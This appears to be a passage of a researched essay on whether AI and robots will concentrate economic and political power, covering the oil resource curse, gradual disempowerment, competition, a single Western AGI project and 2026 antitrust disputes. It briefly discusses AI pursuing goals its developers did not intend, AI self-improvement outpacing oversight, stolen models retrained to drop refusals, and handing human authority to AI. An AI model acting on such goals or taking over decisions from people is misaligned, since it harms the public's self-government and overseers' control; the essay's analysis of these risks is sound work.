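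Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the data in *The Big Oil Change*. They agreed that there was no strong curse before the 1970s, but found a marked one from about 1980. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year before 1918, so much of the long record provides little evidence about oil's effect. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as the oil producers. Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing oil states only with their own past, because oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s while countries without oil became much more so.

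Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking over the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove this caused the change.

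A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), examined 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them had become more democratic. Pro-democracy protests increased as government revenue fell, which fits the theory, though the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

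This is fairly good evidence that oil money helps autocrats stay in power, but the most advanced AI companies outside China are mostly in a democracy. Andersen and Ross cite research that finds no average effect of oil on existing democracies. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, suggest why an average could mislead. They studied about 950 Brazilian municipalities, which receive offshore oil royalties under a formula that local politicians cannot influence. The money helped incumbents win re-election mainly where local institutions were weak. Incumbents there hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns.

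Before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest and capable civil service. It now holds more than $300,000 per citizen in a fund that invests its oil income. Drago and Laine treat Norway as proof that good government can overcome the resource curse, though they doubt that many countries could copy it. But Norway is a weaker test of their argument than it seems. No democracy has yet had to survive when the state didn't need its people, and the Norwegian state still relies on its citizens to fund most of its spending, staff its offices and serve in its army.

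AI also differs from oil in that its profits now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before nationalisation. The research on the resource curse would apply most directly if governments collected a large part of those profits in tax. If the companies kept the money, the danger would be closer to Zingales's loop, in which firms use their wealth to buy influence.

### Gradual disempowerment

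Kulveit and colleagues describe how the public could lose its influence without anyone seizing power. Companies let AI make decisions because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. Governments automate their offices and armies to save money and keep up with other states. People turn to AI for advice and company because it is patient and always available. Each choice makes sense to the person making it, but together they leave fewer situations in which anyone needs a human.

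In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking part of the economy and can no longer steer their government. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

To remedy this, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could shift the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens would depend for their living on a state that needed very little from them. But people without wages would be even weaker with no income at all, so the warning is a reason to be careful about who controls the payments rather than to reject them.

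Gradual disempowerment differs from oligarchy because company owners and ministers might lose control along with everyone else if they come to rely on systems too fast and complicated for them to follow.

### What robots add to the argument

While AI does only mental work, people who do physical work can still strike. Dockers, lorry drivers, nurses, electricians and the technicians who maintain data centres could bring an economy to a halt. 80,000 Hours puts knowledge workers at 20 to 30 per cent of the world's labour force, so software alone would leave employers dependent on most of the rest. Soldiers and police officers could still refuse orders. The argument therefore holds in full only if there are very large numbers of capable robots, and robots can build and repair other robots.

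Manual workers might gain bargaining power at first. If AI made mental work cheap, the tasks that only people could do would limit how much the economy could produce, and pay for them could rise. But Drago and Laine expect some people who lose office jobs to look for manual ones, and employers can replace strikers more easily when many others want the work. Robots could also weaken a strike without replacing every worker, if they kept ports, power stations and food supplies running until the strikers ran out of money.

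Household robots threaten the public's bargaining power much less than industrial and military robots do. Most housework is unpaid, and people cannot force a government to give way by refusing to do it. Paid cleaners and carers have some leverage that robots could take away, but a government can survive a strike by them more easily than one by dockers or soldiers.

Household humanoids could still weaken the public's bargaining power indirectly. Making them in large numbers would lower the cost of general-purpose robot bodies, and recordings from homes could help train robots for other work. Elon Musk has called Tesla's planned humanoids a "robot army", but defeating soldiers would require far more capability than folding laundry.

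### How secure the premises are

The full argument has seven premises:

1. Rulers have needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Observed.
2. This need is a main reason why states gave people schools, rights and a say in government. Disputed: Drago and Laine themselves also credit the ideas of the Enlightenment and growing wealth.
3. Governments that can live without their citizens' taxes respond to them less. Disputed: the evidence is good for autocracies with oil since about 1980, but weak for established democracies.
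4. AI will do most mental work better and more cheaply than people. Forecast: progress since 2025 has made it more plausible.
5. Robots will do most physical work, including that of soldiers and police officers. Forecast: robots have further to go than software.
6. A few people will control most of these machines. Forecast and disputed: competitors or open-weight models could spread control more widely.
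7. Elections, courts and rival elites will fail to stop them. Disputed.

Forecasts of full automation vary widely even when the same people make them. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so neither date is very reliable. The survey also predates the latest advances.

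### Elections, courts and rival elites

80,000 Hours accepts that voters, journalists and civil society would resist a takeover to defend their influence, and that most powerful people would also lose if one small group pulled ahead. But it argues that events might move too fast for them, because elections come only every few years and voters might not understand what had changed until it was too late. This argument is strongest if AI improves very suddenly. Slower progress would give legislatures and courts more time to act, though Kulveit and colleagues think the public could lose influence even then.

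Few retired people have jobs or serve in the army, yet democratic governments seek their support because they vote. This is a reason to doubt that political power depends on work. The counterargument is that the voting system depends on other people's work. Officials count the ballots, and police officers carry out court orders. A judge who ruled against the owner of an automated police force would need people or machines to enforce the ruling. Elections and courts could therefore survive automation if the machines that enforced the law followed the law rather than their owner's orders.

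Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat the public as onlookers. Workers have often organised against new machines. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than weavers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's welfare states perhaps better able to absorb job losses.

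Kulveit and colleagues answer that a state with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it became dangerous. 80,000 Hours adds that strikes and uprisings would have no "bite" once machines did all the economic and military work. These replies concern a later period than Jedlička's examples. Until robots are good and numerous enough to do this work, workers can still use strikes and votes to demand a share in the ownership of AI or legal limits on how the police and army use it. It is uncertain whether those gains would last once workers had lost their leverage. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

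### Whether the warnings could backfire

80,000 Hours worries that talking about power grabs could inspire ambitious people to attempt them, or convince rival groups that they must seize power before someone else does. Measures against one kind of power grab can also raise the risk of another. For example, closer government control of AI companies would make a takeover by their executives harder, but might make one by officials easier.

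The profile therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It prefers the term "power concentration" to "power grabs" because it is less adversarial, and favours measures that would be hard to abuse, such as transparency rules and audits for hidden loyalties. Publishing a detailed scenario is in tension with this caution, but silence would also have drawbacks. Legislators are unlikely to require audits for a danger they have never heard of, and the companies and governments with the most powerful AI can work out these routes themselves.

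## The case that competition will spread the gains

Fears of oligarchy and of people losing their bargaining power depend on the assumption that a few owners will control AI and robots for a long time. Those who trust competition doubt that this will happen. Some expect rivals to copy every successful product and undercut its price. Others think people will adopt AI slowly enough for legislatures and courts to deal with problems as they appear. Technology investors such as Marc Andreessen argue that large firms stay dominant because of regulation.

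### Fast followers and thin profits

High profits usually attract competitors. If a robot costs $8,000 to make and sells for $20,000, another company can make money selling a similar one for $15,000, and a third can undercut both. Economists who expect buyers to get most of the value often cite William Nordhaus's work, which found that innovators keep only a small share of it.

A natural monopoly is an exception, because one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two can. AI seems to be one, since training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. Some legal scholars also expect a leading developer to attract more users, collect more data from them and so build a better model.

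*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib, disputes this. It points to "fast followers", companies that stay a few months behind the leaders at much lower cost. Their costs are lower partly because models improve slowly as developers add computing power. Suppose a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is now the computing power used in training. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error only 12 per cent higher, since 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better methods also halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $12.5 million two years later. The leader can then charge high prices only for tasks that cheaper models, many of them open-weight, cannot yet do.

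Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having more users gives a developer a lasting lead. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method depends more on good problems and virtual environments than on records of customers' conversations. Robots may be different because they already learn from recordings made in homes. Goldstein and Salib accept that an AI learning an electrician's job might need practice in the real world.

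Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario for 2045 in which large AI companies earn modest profits. World output has grown from $110 trillion to $672 trillion, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent, about what American grocery shops earn, so each makes $100 billion. Google earns about that much today, in an economy one-sixth the size. They call the scenario plausible rather than likely, and say it would give the companies' investors poor returns.

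Investors evidently expect the leading AI developers to do well despite competition. According to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60 per cent of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in early 2025, the article's author had suggested that it might ruin such investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since greatly increased their revenue, so fast followers have not taken away their customers, though higher revenue does not necessarily mean higher profit.

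The argument would fail if leading developers kept high profit margins for years after cheaper models had matched their products. It would also fail if followers fell further behind, which could happen if AI sped up AI research and the leaders kept their best models to themselves. Goldstein and Salib accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, and that a dominant company in either market could capture the gains even if they are right about models.

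### Slow adoption and time to respond

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It separates inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own pace. Even if a laboratory trained an excellent robot model tomorrow, a manufacturer would still have to build a safe machine around it and persuade families to let it into their homes.

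If this is right, no company could take over most housework, let alone most paid work, before competitors and legislators noticed. But Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing mainly against the idea of an uncontrollable superintelligence, and they named inequality as a likely harm of AI. Their argument implies that institutions would have time to prevent an oligarchy, but not that they would use it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more emphasis on how much must change. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of medicines, but clinical trials take years. Unlike some critics of AI hype, Kapoor and colleagues also ask how to make testing faster. They want to keep existing institutions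 for their stability, but seriously reform them.

If AI replaced large numbers of workers across many industries within a few years, the claim about speed would be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues are looking for early signs by testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, an ability that might let AI improve its successors. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. The objection is sound, but a gradual start would still give governments a chance to act early.

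Slow adoption could also help a dominant firm by giving it years to buy competitors and befriend officials. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, which would make this harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up to the 2025 essay, opposes attempts to stop AI from spreading because they depend on a single chokepoint. It argues instead for preparing many parts of society to withstand misuse.

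### Regulation as a barrier to entry

Andreessen expects AI to spread because its owners are greedy. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay published by his investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he argues that the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everyone. His example is Tesla, which used the money from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars. He expects AI companies to compete in the same way until customers "capture most of the generated value".

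He thinks regulation could prevent this, and compares its supporters to the "Baptists" and "bootleggers" of American Prohibition. Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while bootleggers wanted a ban because they profited from selling it illegally. In his view, people who sincerely warn about AI likewise help large firms get rules that protect them from competitors. His main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left them much larger. This is weak evidence that the law made them grow, since several had already taken over failing competitors during the 2008 crisis.

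In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) write that successful start-ups "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Their firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, accused large technology companies of using forums on Capitol Hill to ask for AI licences that would shut out most competitors.

This could work through fixed costs. Suppose a law requires every maker of household robots to spend $2 million a year on audits and lawyers. Both firms below earn $1,500 on each robot before this cost.

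| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Robots sold per year | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Compliance cost per robot | $2 | $2,000 |
| Profit or loss per robot | $1,498 profit | $500 loss |

The large firm might welcome such a law, because $2 per robot is much cheaper than a price war. Matt Perault, who leads AI policy at a16z and previously worked at Meta, told Lawfare that compliance costs affect large and small companies differently. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, he adds that some of the start-ups a16z has invested in may not even have a general counsel.

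The effect of regulation on competition depends largely on how legislators write the law. They could exempt small firms, or charge $20 for each robot sold, which would cost both firms the same per machine. A rule that let customers take their data to another maker would help newcomers. Andreessen's argument is therefore stronger against costly licences than against regulation in general. If he is right, markets with few rules will stay open to start-ups, so a lightly regulated market that a few firms dominated for years would be evidence against his argument.

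Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in these claims. Andreessen ends his essay by promising that the firm will back as many AI builders as it can. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that the agenda shields the firm's investments from consumer protection. The firm's interest doesn't make the claims wrong, but those about compliance costs come from people it employs.

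Andreessen Horowitz also sees open-weight models as a remedy for concentration. *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses what would happen if a handful of developers dominated AI. In it, Horowitz defends open models as a source of competition. In July 2026, the firm signed a public letter supporting open models, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Axios notes that they all probably expect such models to increase demand for what they sell. Three of the signatories are among the world's largest companies, so the dispute over open models is not just between start-ups and incumbents.

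### What happened with household appliances

Andreessen says everyone eventually "gets the thing", and the spread of household appliances mostly supports this. In the table, the years when half of American homes had each technology come from The Pietist Schoolman's blog post *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012). The later dates and the mobile phone figures come from P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time*.

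| Technology | Half of American homes | Later spread |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1924 | All homes by 1956, after 48 years |
| Refrigerator | 1942 | All homes by 1971, after 47 years |
| Washing machine | 1964 | No date given |
| Mobile phone | No date given | From 10 to 96 per cent in 25 years, by 2019 |

The periods are only roughly comparable because they have different starting points. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2026), a widely used dataset, had to combine more than a dozen sources.

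Washing machines spread slowly. The World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century's most disruptive technologies* (2015) reports that only about a third of households had a washer or a vacuum cleaner in the 1920s. Refrigerators were rarer then, but some 20 years later more than two-thirds of Americans owned one. Bowden and Offer found in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (1994) that housework appliances spread more slowly than entertainment appliances in both the United States and Britain. Household robots might also spread slowly if families prefer to spend their money on entertainment.

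American buyers could choose household appliances from many companies, including General Electric, Westinghouse, Maytag, Whirlpool and Frigidaire, which General Motors owned for decades. None of these companies came to govern the country. General Electric did have political influence, and in the 1950s it paid Ronald Reagan to host its television programme and speak at its factories. But it also made turbines, jet engines and military equipment, so its influence did not come only from appliances.

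The companies that supplied the electricity became more powerful than most appliance makers. By the early 1930s, eight holding companies controlled about three-quarters of America's privately owned power industry, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the largest groups. But a power company could not easily favour one brand of washing machine, because they all used the same current, and Maytag could not switch off a machine after selling it. A household robot that needs updates and an account with its maker would be more like a telephone, which is useless without the network.

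### Telephones and smartphones

According to Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019), the telephone took 66 years to go from about 10 to 90 per cent of American homes. AT&T, which grew out of Alexander Graham Bell's company, dominated the business for most of that time. After Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. It rented telephones to its subscribers and long forbade them to attach other makers' devices. Regulators ended that ban in 1968, and an antitrust settlement broke up the company in 1984.

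AT&T's history supports part of Andreessen's argument, because regulators accepted its monopoly for decades in return for control over its prices. But the company had begun to absorb its competitors before most of that regulation existed, and it took government action to break it up. The telephone's slow adoption did not prevent the monopoly either.

Smartphones show that an industry can be competitive in one part and concentrated in another. Dozens of companies make handsets, and Nokia and BlackBerry lost their lead within a few years. But nearly every smartphone runs Apple's iOS or Google's Android, and both companies have charged app developers commissions of up to 30 per cent. Neither company needed a licensing law to reach this position, which counts against the idea that regulation is the main cause of dominance.

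Android also shows the limits of open software. Anyone may use its basic code, but most phone makers outside China want Google's app store, and Google attached conditions to it. The European Commission fined Google for some of these conditions in 2018. An open-weight robot model could likewise leave power with whichever company ran the app store and customer accounts, even if many firms built the robots' bodies, including the numerous Chinese makers.

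### Disagreement over antitrust

People who trust competition disagree about whether governments need to protect it. Goldstein and Salib suggest that even if AI were a natural monopoly, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation needs enough competition to push firms but enough profit to reward them. Goldstein and Salib think an industry with about four leaders and many fast followers may be close to ideal. They warn that utility-style control of prices and quality would slow progress.

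Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators block large companies from buying start-ups. Such purchases encourage people to start companies by rewarding founders and investors, but they can also remove a future competitor, as AT&T's purchases did. An investment firm earns money when a large company buys one of its start-ups, even if customers then have fewer choices.

Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, calls on policymakers to keep the AI market "contestable", meaning open to newcomers. A speech published by Brookings as *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns, as the AI Now Institute does, that the largest technology firms could dominate AI. Corrigan and the speaker both value competition as a source of innovation but doubt it will survive without help.

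Andreessen also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about other kinds of regulation and about inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence, but a reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses. Andreessen is much more hostile to new AI laws. He also denies that technology is driving inequality, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make it worse if it follows the pattern of earlier technologies.

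### Cheap products and few owners

Critics can accept that competition will give households cheap robots and still fear the people who own the companies, because low prices show that buyers benefit but show little about who holds the shares. Andreessen's own example of Tesla supports them, since its customers got more affordable electric cars and Elon Musk became the richest man in the world.

Goldstein and Salib's scenario has the same problem. If investors valued each company at 20 times its annual profit of $100 billion, it would be worth $2 trillion, and a founder with a tenth of the shares would have $200 billion. The founder could put $2 billion into politics by spending 1 per cent of that. Because the economy would be about six times larger than it is now, the founder would be less dominant than someone with the same fortune today, but could still outspend almost everyone else in an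 election.

Goldstein and Salib concede that competition among AI companies does not guarantee that the gains reach ordinary people. They favour policies that spread the gains widely, and think taxes and regulation would probably do this better than new forms of company ownership. Their answer to narrow ownership therefore depends on governments being able to tax the owners, and critics such as Jeffrey Winters expect the owners to resist this.

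## The case for few developers under public control

Some people who fear accidents and misuse would rather have a handful of companies than hundreds build the most powerful AI, provided a government controls what those companies do. They argue that companies with fewer rivals feel less pressure to skimp on safety, that dangerous models are harder for criminals to obtain when few companies have them, and that governments can supervise a few firms more easily than many.

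### Less pressure to skimp on safety

Suppose two developers each have a new model that needs three more months of safety tests. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so each has a reason to skip the tests whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both wait. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that each developer may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all developers to stop training powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

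A small group of developers can agree on limits, and check that everyone keeps to them, more easily than a large group can. Four developers form six pairs that have to trust each other, while forty form 780.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, warns of a commercial "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He also believes competition can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

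Reducing the number of developers may slow AI development less than this argument suggests, because two closely matched companies can race as hard as ten. Only a handful of companies lead the field now, and Amodei wrote his essays because he thought they were moving too fast.

### Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to help with a biological weapon and ban the customer who asked. It loses that control if someone steals the model's parameters or if the company publishes them, because others can then retrain the model to remove its refusals. Fewer developers mean fewer places where this can happen. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance a year of letting a dangerous model escape, the chance of at least one escape would be:

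1 − 0.98ⁿ

This comes to about 8 per cent for four developers and 55 per cent for forty. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the formula assumes that thieves try equally hard in both cases. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question that assumption in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Hadshar and Davidson think a single large project could have better security but would attract more serious attacks, and might attract them sooner.

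If cheaper developers catch up within months, as Goldstein and Salib argue, keeping dangerous abilities in a few hands would only delay their spread. The delay could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix weaknesses before criminals got a model that could find them.

### Supervising a handful of firms

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each frontier developer, with nearly the same access as employees. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Few people have the skills to evaluate frontier developers, and if each developer needed 20 specialists, four developers would need 80 and 400 would need 8,000.

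Anthropic has accepted such evaluators voluntarily. Amodei wants legislation to require them, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. He also wants a limit on how far AI may build its own successors, and a slower pace of development.

The US federal government has so far relied mainly on companies' promises, although some states have passed binding laws. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

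Having few firms makes supervision easier, but it still requires a capable public institution. Felstead notes that Anthropic itself says no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous. Political institutions are also slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

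### Competing with China

The national-security version of the argument is that only very large companies can pay for the computing power needed to stay ahead of China. Breaking them up, or slowing them while Chinese developers continue, could then give China the lead. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants America to keep its export controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety.

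A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. A country twelve months ahead could spend six of them on safety tests and still finish first, which a two-month lead would not allow. But Hadshar and Davidson warn that if a government had centralised AI development to beat China, it might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time.

The need to compete with China is a better argument for large developers than for few developers, since five large developers could compete with both China and each other. Companies can also cite this need as a patriotic reason to resist regulation, and Zingales warned that firms gain influence by presenting their interests as a noble cause.

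### A single Western project

Some plans would merge Western AGI developers into one project, closely tied to the American government. Forethought compares this with keeping several projects:

| Concern | How one project could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Racing in the West | There would be no Western competitor to beat | Developers would no longer compete to be safer or examine each other's systems |
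| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could extend America's lead | Bureaucracy could slow the work, and China could speed up or blockade Taiwan |
| Theft | The project could get the government's best security | Spies would try harder to break in |
| Power | The government could build in checks and balances | The project could later ignore them |

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power, but they stressed how uncertain they were. Competing developers have to sell good models to survive, whereas a single project could keep its best models for itself and leave everyone else far behind. Fewer outside experts would also be able to expose wrongdoing. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but it could also reverse that policy.

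Their conclusion depends on how they weigh the danger of concentrated power against the danger of catastrophe from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They put the chance of such a catastrophe at under 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept much more concentrated power to reduce that chance even modestly.

They also reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. If AGI brought in $500 billion and cost $200 billion to develop, two developers could each take half the revenue and still make a profit. They worry more that AI could improve itself so quickly that no one could catch the leader. To prevent this, they suggest requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. This danger has become more pressing since 2024.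 Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation.

Later work at Forethought compared projects led by the United Nations, one government, private companies and a coalition of countries. One possible model is Intelsat, which began as an international organisation running communications satellites as commercial infrastructure. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours a project that would have a monopoly on AGI and make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Countries outside the project would share in the benefits, so they would have less reason to steal AI models or race to build AGI themselves. The hard part would be persuading the leading country to share control of something it might be able to build alone.

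### The antitrust waiver and the September lawsuit

Companies could remain separate and agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. Felstead thinks they might treat a pause in AI development this way. The Supreme Court has rejected a safety defence before, from an engineers' association that said it banned competitive bidding to protect the public.

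Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, when a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop work on it and tell the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until the danger was dealt with. The legal risk would be small if each company decided for itself, larger if each signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, and largest if they all signed a formal agreement. The commitments and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

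On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Altman said the work could begin without an antitrust exemption.

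Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and argue that an agreement to slow progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that a company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation, but they object to what their complaint calls "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

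The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and public posts in support of an essay are weaker evidence than a contract. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked governments to help slow AI development, but that does little to suggest a private deal.

Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He opposes a general exemption because it could shield ordinary collusion. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements". Both arguments support public rules, but Trump rejected calls for regulation that September.

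### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

Public control of AI also requires people to keep making the important decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

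Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-government. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

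Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is less clear for an example in his earlier 2024 essay, which described a possible future economy where AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps using human values. Dividing a country's income is much closer to governing than driving a car is.

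The fewer companies that build the most capable AI, the more their leaders' views on this matter. Voters elected none of these men.

### A bigger prize, a stronger state and captured supervisors

One of critics' three main objections to having few developers is that it could increase racing, which it was supposed to reduce. A single AGI project would be more valuable to control than one of ten, so companies and foreign governments would fight harder over it. Hadshar and Davidson expect that if the West centralised, China would speed up its own work and try harder to steal American models.

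Another reply is that an unchecked state may be worse than an unchecked company, because a state also has police, courts and an army. While the two are separate, a company can refuse an official's demand, as Anthropic did in its conflict with the US Department of War, and the government can punish the company. Merging them would weaken both checks and could make a coup easier.

Supervisors can also come to serve the companies they supervise. They may rely on those companies for information or hope to work for them later. In the fictional story by 80,000 Hours, the government's AI council gets its advice from systems built by one of the companies it is meant to control.

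Strict rules can also protect the firms that ask for them, as Andreessen argues. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An industry-wide slowdown could help it stay ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is unnecessary.

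### Why the case is weaker for household robots

These arguments concern AI models that could cause a catastrophe, and they apply poorly to household robots. A robot maker that rushes might sell a machine that drops a kettle or traps a child's fingers. This is a serious danger, but regulators can require tests and recalls, as they do with cars, without limiting the number of makers.

Keeping dangerous abilities in few hands makes even less sense for most robots, since a machine like a robot vacuum can't teach a criminal to make biological weapons. Hacking is a risk, but concentration could make it worse. If one company ran ten million humanoids, an intruder who took over its update system could reach all of them. If ten companies split those robots equally, the same break-in would reach one million.

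Governments also have long experience of supervising many appliance makers. They can set a common standard and have a laboratory test each model of robot before it goes on sale. Updates can change a robot's behaviour after the test, so regulators would have to check important updates too. If a robot depends on a frontier AI model, the government can supervise the model's developer and still let dozens of companies build the robots that use it.

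## Is control over AI models and computing power concentrating?

A robot maker that needs a general-purpose model has to get one from a developer, and the developer has to get computing power. The price each pays depends on how many suppliers it can choose from. In late 2026, several developers compete hard to sell models, but five companies own most of the computing power, and parts of chip manufacturing are close to monopolies.

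### Why AI could end up with few suppliers

Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* why the market for models could shrink to a few firms or even one. One reason is that training is expensive, and a developer with more users can spread the cost over more people. If training costs $3 billion, a developer with 100 million users spends $30 per user, while one with 10 million spends $300. The smaller developer has to charge more, accept a loss or offer something the larger one doesn't.

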